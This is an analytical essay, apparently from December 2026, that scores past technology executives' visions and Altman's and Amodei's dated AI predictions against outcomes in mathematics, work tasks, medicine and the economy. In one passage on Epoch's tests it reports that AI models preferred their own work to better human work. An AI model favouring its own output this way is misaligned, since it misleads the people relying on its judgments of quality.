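Some of the authors can point out that they held these views before they had companies to promote. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He and others founded OpenAI that December. The beliefs that the Anthropic founder described to Contrary Research also predate Anthropic, but the group was working for OpenAI at the time, which also needed to raise money.

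This reply works better for the warnings than for the hopes, since the early statements are mostly about danger. It is a weak defense of Zuckerberg, who had run Meta for two decades before he wrote about superintelligence, and whose enthusiasm for open models has varied with how Meta was doing against its competitors.

VandeHei, summarizing a book by the journalist Kevin Roose, suggests that Amodei and Altman differ in sincerity. In his summary, Amodei believes that he is building something like the atomic bomb and has to get there before more reckless people do, while Altman is a gifted salesman who, according to many former colleagues, tells different people different things. These sketches are secondhand, and some of the former colleagues now compete with Altman. But the sketch of Amodei shows a difficulty with the whole debate, because a man who sincerely thinks he must win the race needs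 money, customers and staff as much as a cynic does, and both would write essays that help to get them.

Cases where a company's beliefs conflict with its business interests are more informative than cases where the two align. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using them. The company now warns investors that it could lose customers over the dispute. These are real consequences, although they came from a refusal and not from an essay.

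Amodei's call for a slowdown is harder to read as fundraising, because a company about to sell shares would not normally suggest that its industry should grow more capable more slowly. Yet investors paid above the planned range two months later, so the suggestion apparently did the sale little harm. Perhaps they didn't believe him, or they noticed that he wanted everyone to slow down together. The price might also have been even higher without the essay. After the sale had closed, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. The news could no longer affect the offer price, but it could still lower the value of the founders' own shares. *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) reports that critics expect being a public company to test Anthropic's promise to put safety ahead of profit. Further delays would be a good sign that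 the company is keeping that promise.

Spread evenly over twenty years, Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments come to about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of its revenue at its third-quarter rate. Mills notes that the company must make some of these payments whether or not customers keep buying, and that customers can cut back quickly. The contracts give Anthropic a strong motive to promote AI. They are also good evidence that its leaders believe a large part of what they promote, because nobody would sign such contracts without expecting demand for AI to last. They are not evidence for the essays' claims about cancer or democracy.

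Finally, a motive doesn't make a claim false. It does make the claim less informative, and a simple calculation shows by how much. In betting terms, a reader who thinks a forecast is as likely to be right as wrong gives it odds of 1. Then:

odds after reading = odds before × (chance he would publish it if true / chance he would publish it if false)

Suppose a reader thinks a forecast has a 50% chance of being true. If an author with nothing to sell would publish it 90% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, seeing it published raises the probability to about 82% (odds of 4.5 to 1). An author whose company needs investors might publish it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, which raises the probability only to 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1). If the author would publish it either way, the probability stays at 50%. It never falls below 50%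 in these cases, so it is a mistake to reject a forecast because its author would profit from it.

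## How earlier visions by technology executives turned out

The record of similar forecasts gives some idea of how far to trust a new one. Technology executives published visions of the future long before the AI essays. Four of the best known are Bill Gates's book "The Road Ahead" (1995), Elon Musk's plans for Tesla (2006 and 2016), Marc Andreessen's essay on software (2011) and Mark Zuckerberg's letter on the metaverse (2021).

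One way to compare these visions is to mark four or five claims from each author. A claim is right if it came true by the date the author gave or implied, right but late if it came true afterwards, and wrong if the date has passed and it still hasn't come true, or if events went the other way. An undated claim is right once it comes true. Some claims are too vague to mark. According to a database of early internet predictions at Elon University in North Carolina, Gates wrote that within ten years "we will start to see substantial shifts in how and where we work", a claim that almost any change in office life would satisfy.

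### Gates and the information highway

Elon University records Gates's prediction that "virtually everything I've talked about in this book" would be broadly available in developed countries within 20 years. His predictions therefore had a deadline of 2015, unless he dated them separately.

His most famous correct prediction is the "wallet PC", a pocket computer that would replace cash. In a passage that Elon University quotes, he imagined a parent sending five dollars from one such wallet to a child's. Apple released the iPhone in 2007, and by 2015 people could do this with a payment app. In another passage quoted there, he correctly predicted that the full "information highway" was unlikely to reach homes for at least a decade. In 2005, most American homes still had no broadband.

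The software agents that Gates predicted in *The Road Ahead*, which would learn from a user's past actions, came late. Thurrott's *Bill Gates Looks Back on “The Road Ahead”* reported that he conceded in 2020 that he had been too optimistic about them. GeekWire (2025), looking back at the book after 30 years, described them as only then arriving. Gates was wrong that mass customization would replace mass production for many kinds of product, often at no extra cost; factories still make most shoes and chairs in standard sizes.

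In 1995, Gates was too cautious about artificial intelligence. He thought programs would eventually recreate some elements of human intelligence, but probably not in his lifetime. He pointed out that every earlier prediction of major advances in AI had been too optimistic. GeekWire notes that he now calls AI the biggest technological advance of his lifetime. His reasoning was sensible but led him to the wrong conclusion, and people who dismiss today's AI forecasts because earlier ones failed are reasoning the same way.

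How well Gates's *The Road Ahead* predicted the future also depends on which edition is judged. His co-author Peter Rinearson told GeekWire that the word "internet" appeared only a couple of times in the 1995 hardback, when Microsoft was betting on its own online service. For the 1996 paperback, Gates and his co-authors went over every sentence and added 20,000 words. A reader who knows only the paperback will credit Gates with foresight he gained after the hardback came out.

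### Musk's two plans for Tesla

In *The Secret Tesla Motors Master Plan*, Musk (2006) wrote more about what his company would do than about what would happen to the world. Tesla would build a sports car, use the money to build a cheaper car, and use that money to build an even cheaper one. He gave no dates. The second model would be a four-door family car at roughly half the sports car's price of $89,000, or about $44,500. The Model S went on sale in 2012 at $57,400, or $49,900 after a federal tax credit, so the price prediction counts as wrong, though inflation explains part of the gap.

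The core of Tesla's plan worked, and the company released an affordable car, the Model 3, in 2017. It was Tesla's fourth model rather than its third because an expensive SUV came before it. The money came partly from share sales and a $465 million government loan.

In *Master Plan, Part Deux*, Musk (2016) wrote that his first plan was "in the final stages of completion", a year before any customer received a Model 3. He also admitted that he had thought its chances of success were very low, so it was hardly a forecast, but people remember it as one now that it has mostly succeeded. Looking back after 15 years, Klender, who writes for the Tesla news site Teslarati, praised the company for "an outstanding job keeping up with" the plan.

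The second plan is easier to check because it contains a date. Musk wrote that an electric heavy truck and a new kind of bus should be ready to unveil in 2017. He unveiled the truck that November, but the first customer didn't receive one until December 2022. The closest match to the bus, a van for up to 20 people, appeared in October 2024.

He also promised that owners would be able to send their cars out to earn money while they were at work, once regulators approved full self-driving. He expected worldwide approval to take about 6 billion miles of driving, and Tesla's cars were then covering just over 3 million miles a day:

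6,000,000,000 / 3,000,000 = 2,000 days

In his July 2016 post "Master Plan, Part Deux", Elon Musk wrote that Tesla owners would be able to have their cars earn money by driving themselves. He expected worldwide regulatory approval to require about 6 billion miles of driving, and Tesla's fleet was then adding about 3 million miles a day. At that rate, the fleet would have reached the total in January 2022, and it should have done so sooner because Tesla was selling more cars every year. But in January 2022 Tesla's drivers still had to watch the road, and no owner's car was earning money by driving itself.

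A number doesn't always make a claim checkable. Musk wrote that a "5 to 10 fold improvement" in car production was achievable by the third version of Tesla's factory, but he didn't say what would improve. Measuring output per worker, per square foot or per dollar would give different answers.

An author who publishes forecasts on his own company's website can also make them harder to find later. Tesla took the 2006 plan off its website in August 2024 (Rogelberg, 2024, *Tesla scrubs Elon Musk's original brainchild manifesto from its website*), though copies survive.

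### Andreessen on software

In *Why Software Is Eating the World*, Andreessen (2011) argued that software companies were about to take over large parts of the economy. He disclosed near the start that his venture capital firm had invested in Facebook, Groupon, Skype, Twitter and Zynga. Few reports on Altman's posts were as open about Altman's interests.

Most people think Andreessen was right. A 2024 podcast episode about his essay, also called *Why Software is Eating the World*, said he "couldn't have been more right", since seven of the world's ten largest companies were by then technology or software businesses. But Andreessen expected new companies to do most of the disrupting, and most of those seven were already giants in 2011. Facebook, one of his own investments, is the best example in his favor. He never defined "disrupted", so his central claim is too vague to grade, though its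 direction was right.

His more specific predictions did badly. He expected at least five billion people to own smartphones within ten years. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, put the number at about 4.3 billion in 2023, two years after his deadline. He also wrote that Microsoft and Oracle were "increasingly threatened with irrelevance" by newer software. Microsoft had just bought Skype, which he praised in the same essay as the fastest-growing telecom company. It later bought LinkedIn, another of his investments, and its market value passed $3 trillion in 2024.

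Andreessen thought health care and education were "next up" for a fundamental transformation. Eight years later, his firm published a podcast titled *Software has Eaten the World…and Healthcare is Next* (Andreessen and Conde, 2019). This forecast is also too vague to check, because people can keep saying a change is next for as long as it doesn't happen.

### Zuckerberg and the metaverse

In October 2021 Zuckerberg renamed his company Meta, after the metaverse, a shared virtual world that people would enter through headsets and glasses. In his *Founder’s Letter, 2021*, he hoped that within a decade the metaverse would "reach a billion people" and host hundreds of billions of dollars of digital commerce. That decade ends in October 2031, so it is too early to say he was wrong.

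It is far off track, though. Reality Labs, which builds Meta's headsets and glasses, took in $443 million and lost $4.129 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese report *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026). *Meta's Reality Labs posts $4.4 billion loss in third quarter* reported sales of $470 million for the same quarter a year earlier, and total losses of more than $70 billion since late 2020. Meta expects the division to lose another $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026, which would bring the total to more than $88 billion, not counting the last quarter of 2025.

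Zuckerberg planned to sell devices at cost or below, so losses alone wouldn't show that the vision had failed. The low sales are stronger evidence. At that quarter's rate they come to about $1.8 billion a year, including sales of AI glasses, which have little to do with a virtual world. The commerce he hoped for would also include other companies' sales, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap between them is very large.

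The letter also contains promises that Meta could keep by itself. Zuckerberg wrote that people would eventually not need a Facebook account to use the company's other services, and in 2022 Meta gave headset owners a separate kind of account. He aimed for low fees for developers and creators, but within six months Meta announced that it would take up to 47.5% of some sales in Horizon Worlds, its virtual world. He also declared that "from now on, we will be metaverse-first", but when Meta (2026) announced its results for that same quarter of 2026, it led with his remark about "delivering personal superintelligence for everyone".

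Zuckerberg could still claim success in 2031 by defining the metaverse broadly. He acknowledged at the time, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Mark Zuckerberg about the Metaverse*, that there was "a lot of ambiguity around what the metaverse means". More than three billion people use Meta's apps every day, so if the company counted some feature of those apps as part of the metaverse, it could announce a billion users immediately.

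### What separates the hits from the misses

| Author | Claim | Due | Company's own decision? | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | No full highway in homes for a decade | 2005 | No | Right |
| Gates | Wallet PC with digital money | 2015 | No | Right |
| Gates | Agents that learn from past activity | 2015 | No | Right but late |
| Gates | Customization replaces mass production in many products | 2015 | No | Wrong |
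| Gates | No humanlike AI in his lifetime | – | No | Wrong |
| Musk | Family car at half the price | – | Yes | Wrong, narrowly |
| Musk | Affordable car | – | Yes | Right |
| Musk | Truck unveiled | 2017 | Yes | Right |
| Musk | Bus unveiled | 2017 | Yes | Right but late |
| Musk | Self-driving cars earn money for owners | about 2022 | Partly | Wrong |
| Andreessen | Five billion smartphone owners | 2021 | No | Wrong |
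| Andreessen | Microsoft and Oracle losing relevance | 2021 | No | Wrong |
| Andreessen | New software companies disrupt many industries | 2021 | No | Too vague |
| Andreessen | Health care and education next | – | No | Too vague |
| Zuckerberg | A billion people in the metaverse | 2031 | No | Not due |
| Zuckerberg | No Facebook account needed | – | Yes | Right |
| Zuckerberg | Low fees for creators | – | Yes | Wrong |
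| Zuckerberg | Metaverse comes first | from 2021 | Yes | Wrong |

Of the 15 claims with a definite result, five came true on time, two came true late, and eight were wrong. Three of the wrong claims were still right about the direction of change. Smartphones did spread to most adults, cars do drive themselves in some cities, and the Model S was much cheaper than the sports car. In total, ten claims got the direction right, but only five met their own dates and figures. If the AI essays follow the same pattern, Amodei's claim that AI will speed up biology deserves more trust than his "5 to 10 years". But direction is also easier to predict, since "computers will do more" has been a safe prediction in any decade since 1950.

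Technology executives found it harder to predict what people would do with a technology than what it would be able to do. GeekWire concluded that most of Gates's wrong predictions were about human behavior. He imagined customers watching by video as a florist arranged their bouquet, which is easy to do now, but hardly anyone wants it. *The Atlantic* had found much the same in 2010, according to Gizmodo's *Bill Gates*. Gates also thought that the internet would become "the universal middleman" and that often the only humans in a sale would be the buyer and the seller. He was right that software would replace many clerks, but the companies that own the software still stand between buyers and sellers. History News Network points out that small brands that set out to sell directly to customers ended up paying huge sums to Facebook and others for advertising.

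Rinearson regrets a different omission. He and Gates wrote about how great it would be when anyone could reach an audience, but he told GeekWire that they hadn't thought enough about how corrosive that might be. Graders would miss this omission under any scoring system, because they can mark only the claims an author makes.

Control over an outcome helped companies fulfill their claims less than one might expect. The companies could largely decide seven of the 15 outcomes themselves, and three of those seven claims came true on time, compared with two of the other eight. If one claim in each group had been marked differently, the difference could disappear or double. A promise can fail simply because the company changes its mind, as when Meta could have kept its fees low but chose not to. The metaverse letter still affects how investors interpret what Zuckerberg says. Morningstar's *Meta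 Earnings* called Reality Labs a "scarring" misallocation of capital that makes investors doubt his spending on AI.

### Larger studies of forecasters

Reviews that cover more people disagree widely, mainly because they grade differently. Admirers of Ray Kurzweil count 115 of his 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", which gives 86%. A stricter reviewer graded the same list in 2022 and counted 7% as correct. Other graders have used a five-step scale from true to false, so their results depend on whether "weakly true" counts as a success.

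The strict reviewer chose well-known futurists from Wikipedia's list to avoid picking people already famous for being right. Patrick Dixon, a business speaker, did best among those whose predictions were definite enough to score, at about 10%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%. Many of the futurists had extended a fast-growing trend without asking what drove it. Gates made the same mistake. He expected computing speed to increase roughly 10,000 times by 2015, the gain that would come from doubling every 18 months for 20 years (about 13.3 doublings). Rajan (2017), in *History of the Internet*, judged that he was wrong.

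People with detailed technical knowledge did better in the same review. Steve Yegge, a software engineer, got about half of the nine predictions he published in 2004 right. The reviewer was also impressed by internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s, in which Gates and Nathan Myhrvold, the third author of "The Road Ahead", foresaw much of how the web would develop. The memos had no dates, and the reviewer couldn't score them as a percentage. The reviewer also included these people after remembering that they had been right, so their record seems only modestly encouraging for the heads of AI labs, who know their subject at least as well. Steve Ballmer had similar information when he ran Microsoft, and he said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

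Holden Karnofsky is kinder to futurists. On his blog, Cold Takes, he reviewed predictions by science fiction writers and found that Arthur C. Clarke was right about as often as Isaac Asimov, but on less impressive predictions. He admits that there is no clear benchmark for a good record. The percentage of predictions that came true means little without some measure of how difficult they were. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled public bets, but he mostly bet against other people's bold claims, and those bets could not be combined into a vision of the future.

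Experts asked about the internet have a mixed record as well. Elon University and the Pew Research Center surveyed them repeatedly from 2004, several times asking what 2020 would be like. Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020) found in *Predicting the Internet* that many of the forecasts were accurate, while others missed important influences on how the technology developed. In politics and economics, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' forecasts fell towards chance about five years ahead. Most of the executives' visions were set 10 or 20 years ahead, though it is probably easier to predict whether a trend in computing will continue than whether a government will fall.

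Gloomy forecasters don't seem to have done any better. Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* in 1968 by saying that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. When this didn't happen, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". Kurzweil has moved his dates too. In 2001 he expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year, and by 2016 he expected this around 2029. *Futurism’s Track Record*, a post on a rationalist forum, advises forecasters to give wide ranges for when an innovation will arrive, which would be less exciting to read but need revising less often.

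### Why four cases can't give a rate

Five of the 15 claims were right, or 33%, but this doesn't establish how often executives' visions succeed. Even if the claims were a random sample of independent predictions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The claims are also neither random nor independent, since they come from four authors, and if Zuckerberg was wrong about demand for the metaverse, that one mistake makes several of his claims wrong.

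People also remember these four texts for different reasons, such as the metaverse letter because it went badly and the first Tesla plan because it went well. Visions that came half true, or came from companies that quietly closed, are much harder to find. News outlets also choose which predictions to cover. Quartz's *The Microsoft co-founder's 70th birthday is today* lists seven predictions that Gates "totally nailed", but another writer could have listed seven that he missed. The choice of claims adds another bias, because precise claims are easier to check and also easier to get wrong. This is largely why Andreessen has no hits in the table.

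A better study would choose its sample before looking at results. It could take every long-term vision that the heads of the 50 largest technology companies published in a year such as 2010, including the forgotten ones, and have two people mark every dated claim. Clearer Thinking, a site about reasoning and decisions, did something similar for Musk. Its researchers searched his posts for words such as "predict" and "forecast", which finds dull predictions as well as famous ones.

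## The AI leaders' dated predictions checked in December 2026

Altman and Amodei have put dates on enough claims for anyone to start grading them, using the same marks as for the visions of Gates, Musk, Andreessen and Zuckerberg. It helps to separate claims about what AI can do from claims about what people gain from it, because AI can prove a theorem without making anyone healthier or richer. The marks below are as of 5 December 2026.

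| Author and date | Claim | Due | About | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, March 2021 | Programs "will read legal documents and give medical advice" | March 2026 | Capability | Right |
| Altman, March 2021 | They "will do assembly-line work and maybe even become companions" | March 2031 | Capability | Not due |
| Altman, March 2021 | They will make "new scientific discoveries" | After March 2031 | Capability | Right, and early |
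| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence is possible "in a few thousand days" | 2030 to 2035, or later | Capability | Not due |
| Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" | End of 2025 | Capability | Right |
| Altman, January 2025 | Those agents may materially change what companies produce | End of 2025 | Benefit | Too vague |
| Altman, June 2025 | 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" | End of 2026 | Capability | Right |
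| Altman, June 2025 | 2027 "may see the arrival of robots that can do tasks in the real world" | End of 2027 | Capability | Not due |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | No firm date | Capability | Not met so far |
| Amodei, October 2024 | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 | 2031 to 2036 at the earliest | Benefit | Not due |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" | 2027 or 2028 at the earliest | Capability | Not due |

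Neither man has made a prediction that has clearly failed so far. This is partly because predictions worded with "may" or "could" are very hard to prove wrong, and partly because the deadlines for all of Amodei's predictions about curing disease are still years away.

### Legal documents and medical advice

Altman published "Moore's Law for Everything" in 2021, twenty months before ChatGPT came out. He argued that AI would make most goods and services much cheaper, and proposed taxing large companies and land to pay every American adult a yearly dividend. He predicted that within five years, "computer programs that can think" would read legal documents and give medical advice. Within ten years, they would work on assembly lines and perhaps keep people company. In the decades after that, they would do almost everything, including making new scientific discoveries.

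The five-year period ended in March 2026. By then, people had been asking chatbots about contracts and medical symptoms for about three years, so the claim is correct as written.

Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that tracks failed predictions, marks Altman's prediction wrong because no AI system reads legal documents or gives medical advice reliably, at a professional standard, without human oversight. Altman didn't promise that, and junior lawyers also read documents under supervision. The site also gives the deadline as 2025, which is too early, and counts the lack of AI assembly-line workers against him, although he gave them until 2031. But the objection about reliability does show how little he committed himself to, since his prediction would have come true even if the medical advice had been terrible.

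### Counting a few thousand days

Altman posted "The Intelligence Age" on 23 September 2024. Counting from that day gives these dates:

| Days | Date |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 16 March 2030 |
| 3,000 | 10 December 2032 |
| 4,000 | 6 September 2035 |

By 5 December 2026, 803 days had passed. "A few" has no upper limit either. Morris extended the count to 5,000 days, which end in June 2038.

Altman would not be wrong even if 2038 arrived without superintelligence, because he wrote only that the date was "possible" and that "it may take longer". He was firm only about getting there eventually, and he gave no date for that, so no date could prove him wrong. He also named no test for superintelligence, so he or anyone else could announce it early. If he had put the chance at 50% by 16 March 2030, readers could at least have compared that with his other forecasts and seen how often he was right at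 those odds.

### Agents at work

Altman made his forecast about agents in "Reflections" in January 2025. Five months later, he wrote in "The Gentle Singularity" that 2025 "has seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work". That line describes something he said had already happened, though people sometimes quote it as a prediction.

The forecast itself held up, mostly because of programming. AI was already doing most of Anthropic's programming by January 2026, Axios reported, and Amodei wrote that month that some of the strongest engineers he had ever met were handing over almost all their coding to AI. Anthropic sells coding agents, so it has a reason to make such claims. But Kahn estimated that AI writes 20% to 40% of the code at most other businesses, and even that lower share would count as joining the workforce.

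Whether agents changed what companies produce depends on which companies Altman meant, and he didn't specify. Agents plainly changed Anthropic's output. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper completed mostly in June 2026, found that most American firms were using AI lightly or not at all. If that was still true in mid-2026, agents can't have changed a typical firm's output much by the end of 2025.

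### New insights in mathematics

Mathematicians supplied the evidence for Altman's boldest short-range claim, the one for 2026. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9% of them. It solved 63% of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27%. At least three of the results are of the kind that wins a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. A result took about three hours of the computing behind an ordinary ChatGPT Pro session, which Leech and colleagues price, very roughly, at $100 to $1,000.

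The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Alpoge released it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. It is 17 million lines long, probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The next day a group of independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed it.

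*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a LessWrong post, gives the most useful overall count. It ranks open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The most resolved in any previous single year was four.

Counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, and they made up 21% of OpenAI's 372. These figures don't support the suspicion some mathematicians had that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can sometimes be done by searching through many cases.

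People can reasonably disagree about whether a proof is an "insight". Nobody has yet produced a version of the Riemann proof that a person could read. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), Alpoge's attempt ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". If an insight is an idea that someone can grasp and use again, nobody has yet gained one from the proof.

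The October papers fit Altman's prediction better. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes of the "clever new ideas" in them (Aaronson, 2026). Outside mathematics, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. By any fair reading, the prediction came true weeks before its deadline.

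It also shows that his 2021 timetable was too cautious. He put new scientific discoveries last, after assembly-line work, but they came before the date he gave for that work. Gates made a similar mistake about AI in 1995. Both men assumed that the work people find intellectually hardest would be the last that machines learned.

Altman's forecast about robots will be hard to grade in December 2027 because robot vacuum cleaners and welding arms already do tasks in the real world. He presumably meant the versatile humanoid robots he describes later in the essay, but he doesn't say so in the sentence with the date.

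### Has powerful AI arrived?

Amodei's definition of powerful AI has several parts that can be checked separately. He wrote that such a system could prove unsolved theorems, and AI systems now do. He also expected it to be "likely similar to today's LLMs in form", meaning large language models like those of 2024. Lockwood, who annotated the essay, found that surprising, but it looks right, since Claude is still a large language model.

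Other parts remain unmet, at least by the models that outsiders can test. Amodei required a system that works by itself for days or weeks with a skill "exceeding that of the most capable humans in the world". Epoch AI tested models on the kinds of jobs its staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, against a much lower standard, the one it expects of its own employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six recent models met this standard on any task. Fable 5.2 did best, averaging 82%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

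These scores are rising quickly. An Epoch researcher who tried to hand his own job to AI saw it fail at every task, and guessed that this would change by the end of the decade. Later, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) put the best models at 65%. Three weeks after that, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center.

Epoch is one small organization, and it tested publicly available models. Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude models that Anthropic keeps internal, so outsiders can't rule out that a lab already has a system closer to Amodei's definition. Still, a system that exceeds the best people in most fields should also be able to do an ordinary employee's work. The business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning it is brilliant at some things and poor at others. Powerful AI as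 Amodei defined it would have far fewer weaknesses.

With 26 days of 2026 left, Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI is likely to pass without its arrival. That won't make him wrong, because he wrote "could" and allowed for "much longer". In October 2024 he gave 2026 as the earliest possible year. In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away, which makes the earliest date January 2027. Over those fifteen months, his earliest date moved back by about twelve. He introduced the new estimate with the words "As I wrote in Machines of Loving Grace", presenting it as unchanged.

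Some of his other claims are more definite. He expects that the current generation of AI may be able to build the next one by itself by January 2027 or 2028. If the present trend continues, he writes, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI is better than people at essentially everything. Fortune gives 2027 as his date for AI beating people "in almost everything". Anthropic told the White House, without hedging, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

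### Medicine before the deadline

Amodei counts the years of progress in biology from the arrival of powerful AI, so even the timeline he called aggressive puts the cures 7 to 12 years after his essay, between October 2031 and October 2036. It is too early to check his list of cures, but there are some early signs.

Shimabukuro (2026) reviewed them in June, with help from ChatGPT. The leading example is rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the protein to target and the molecule that targets it. In a randomized trial published in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The results were promising, but trials of that size come well before approval, and Shimabukuro lists no AI-discovered drug that has got further.

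Vaccines are at an even earlier stage. The University of Cambridge and the company DIOSynVax tested a coronavirus vaccine with an active ingredient designed entirely by computer simulation. It produced immune responses to the viruses behind COVID and SARS and to related bat viruses, but the test included only 39 healthy volunteers, and an immune response does not prove that a vaccine protects people.

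Regulators increasingly see AI in drug submissions. The US Food and Drug Administration handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023. Most used AI in a supporting role, such as helping to design a trial or check a drug's safety. Amodei had asked readers not to think of AI in biology as a tool for analyzing data, so submissions like these are little evidence about the virtual biologist he had in mind.

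The distance to his targets is very large.

| Amodei's target | Where things stood in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cancer deaths down by 95% or more | US death rate down 34% since 1991, with about 626,000 deaths expected in 2026 |
| Alzheimer's prevented | Drugs slow the early stages, and 158 candidate treatments are in trials |
| Lifespan doubled to about 150 | Gains in life expectancy have slowed since 1990 in the longest-lived populations |

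A 95% cut would bring American cancer deaths down to about 31,000 a year at the present size and age of the population.

Shimabukuro fairly concludes that medicine is "on course for acceleration, not completion". But Shimabukuro also concludes that the biggest goals are out of reach by 2033, which judges Amodei against a 2028 to 2033 window he never gave. His own most aggressive window starts three years later. Trials also take so long that the absence of cures in 2026 is very weak evidence about his prediction. The number of AI-designed drugs that enter large trials between now and 2030 will be a better indicator. If that number stays low after powerful AI arrives, the tenfold claim will look doubtful long before its deadline.

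### Building AI and using it

Economic benefits should appear sooner than medical ones, which usually require clinical trials, but so far they are small. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that data center construction had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. Spending on data centers had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about three-quarters of the extra spending went to imports, which don't add to GDP.

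These figures measure the effect of building AI, and a country would get a similar lift from building anything else on that scale. Gains from using AI would appear as higher productivity, which Furman left out of the calculation. He thinks there are signs of such gains but calls them "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also found small effects, and suspect that the recent improvement in American productivity began with factors that predate generative AI.

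Furman is more hopeful about the future. He told the Chinese business outlet Yicai in July that he expects annual productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to 2.5%, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. Over ten years, growth of 2.5% would raise output per hour by 28%, compared with 16% at the old rate. Growth of 10% would multiply it by 2.6. He says some companies have become less productive for now because their staff spend time working out how to use AI. Most have hardly started, and perhaps a tenth have learned how to use it and gained a lot.

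Mathematics is the most extreme case of capability without benefit. Aaronson says he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. He also thinks that anyone who keeps raising this point misunderstands how mathematics works, because its ideas eventually advance science and technology. He is probably right about that, but those advances can take decades, and Altman and Amodei promised many benefits within ten years.

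### What Altman says he got wrong

Altman has conceded part of this. On 23 August 2026 the podcaster David Senra released a long interview with him, "Sam Altman on Building OpenAI & Betting on the Impossible". The fullest account of it is a Chinese transcript, Huxiu's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026). Altman told Senra that when GPT-4 appeared in 2023, he expected AI to upend the software industry quickly, and that he was wrong about the speed. People kept buying from the same companies and wanted to use their tools in familiar ways. He said that the economy has a great deal of inertia and that everyone's timelines had been too aggressive. He was partly glad, because slower change is smoother.

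He used himself as an example. He has Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work, but he still clicks through his email looking for the message that is easiest to answer. The AI Corner quotes the original English: "I have for 20 years been using computers the same way." He blamed the products as well as the habits, and compared today's AI to smartphones before the iPhone.

The admission doesn't lower Altman's score in the table, because he never published the expectation he gave up as a forecast. It even makes one line in "The Intelligence Age" look more accurate, where he wrote that "most jobs will change more slowly than most people think". But in "The Gentle Singularity", fourteen months before the interview, he wrote that people would "assimilate new tools quickly", and he used that to reassure readers about losing their jobs. On the evidence so far, Cowen was right when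 he told Amodei in 2024 that change would come more slowly than Amodei expected.

Inertia is also a convenient explanation for the head of an AI company, because it implies that the technology is ready and only the customers are slow. Furman's three groups support this explanation, since most firms have barely tried the technology. Epoch's tests suggest a second cause. A model that scores 82% on a task leaves nearly a fifth of the work undone or wrong, and someone has to find that part before the rest is usable. A company may hold back for this reason rather than out of habit.
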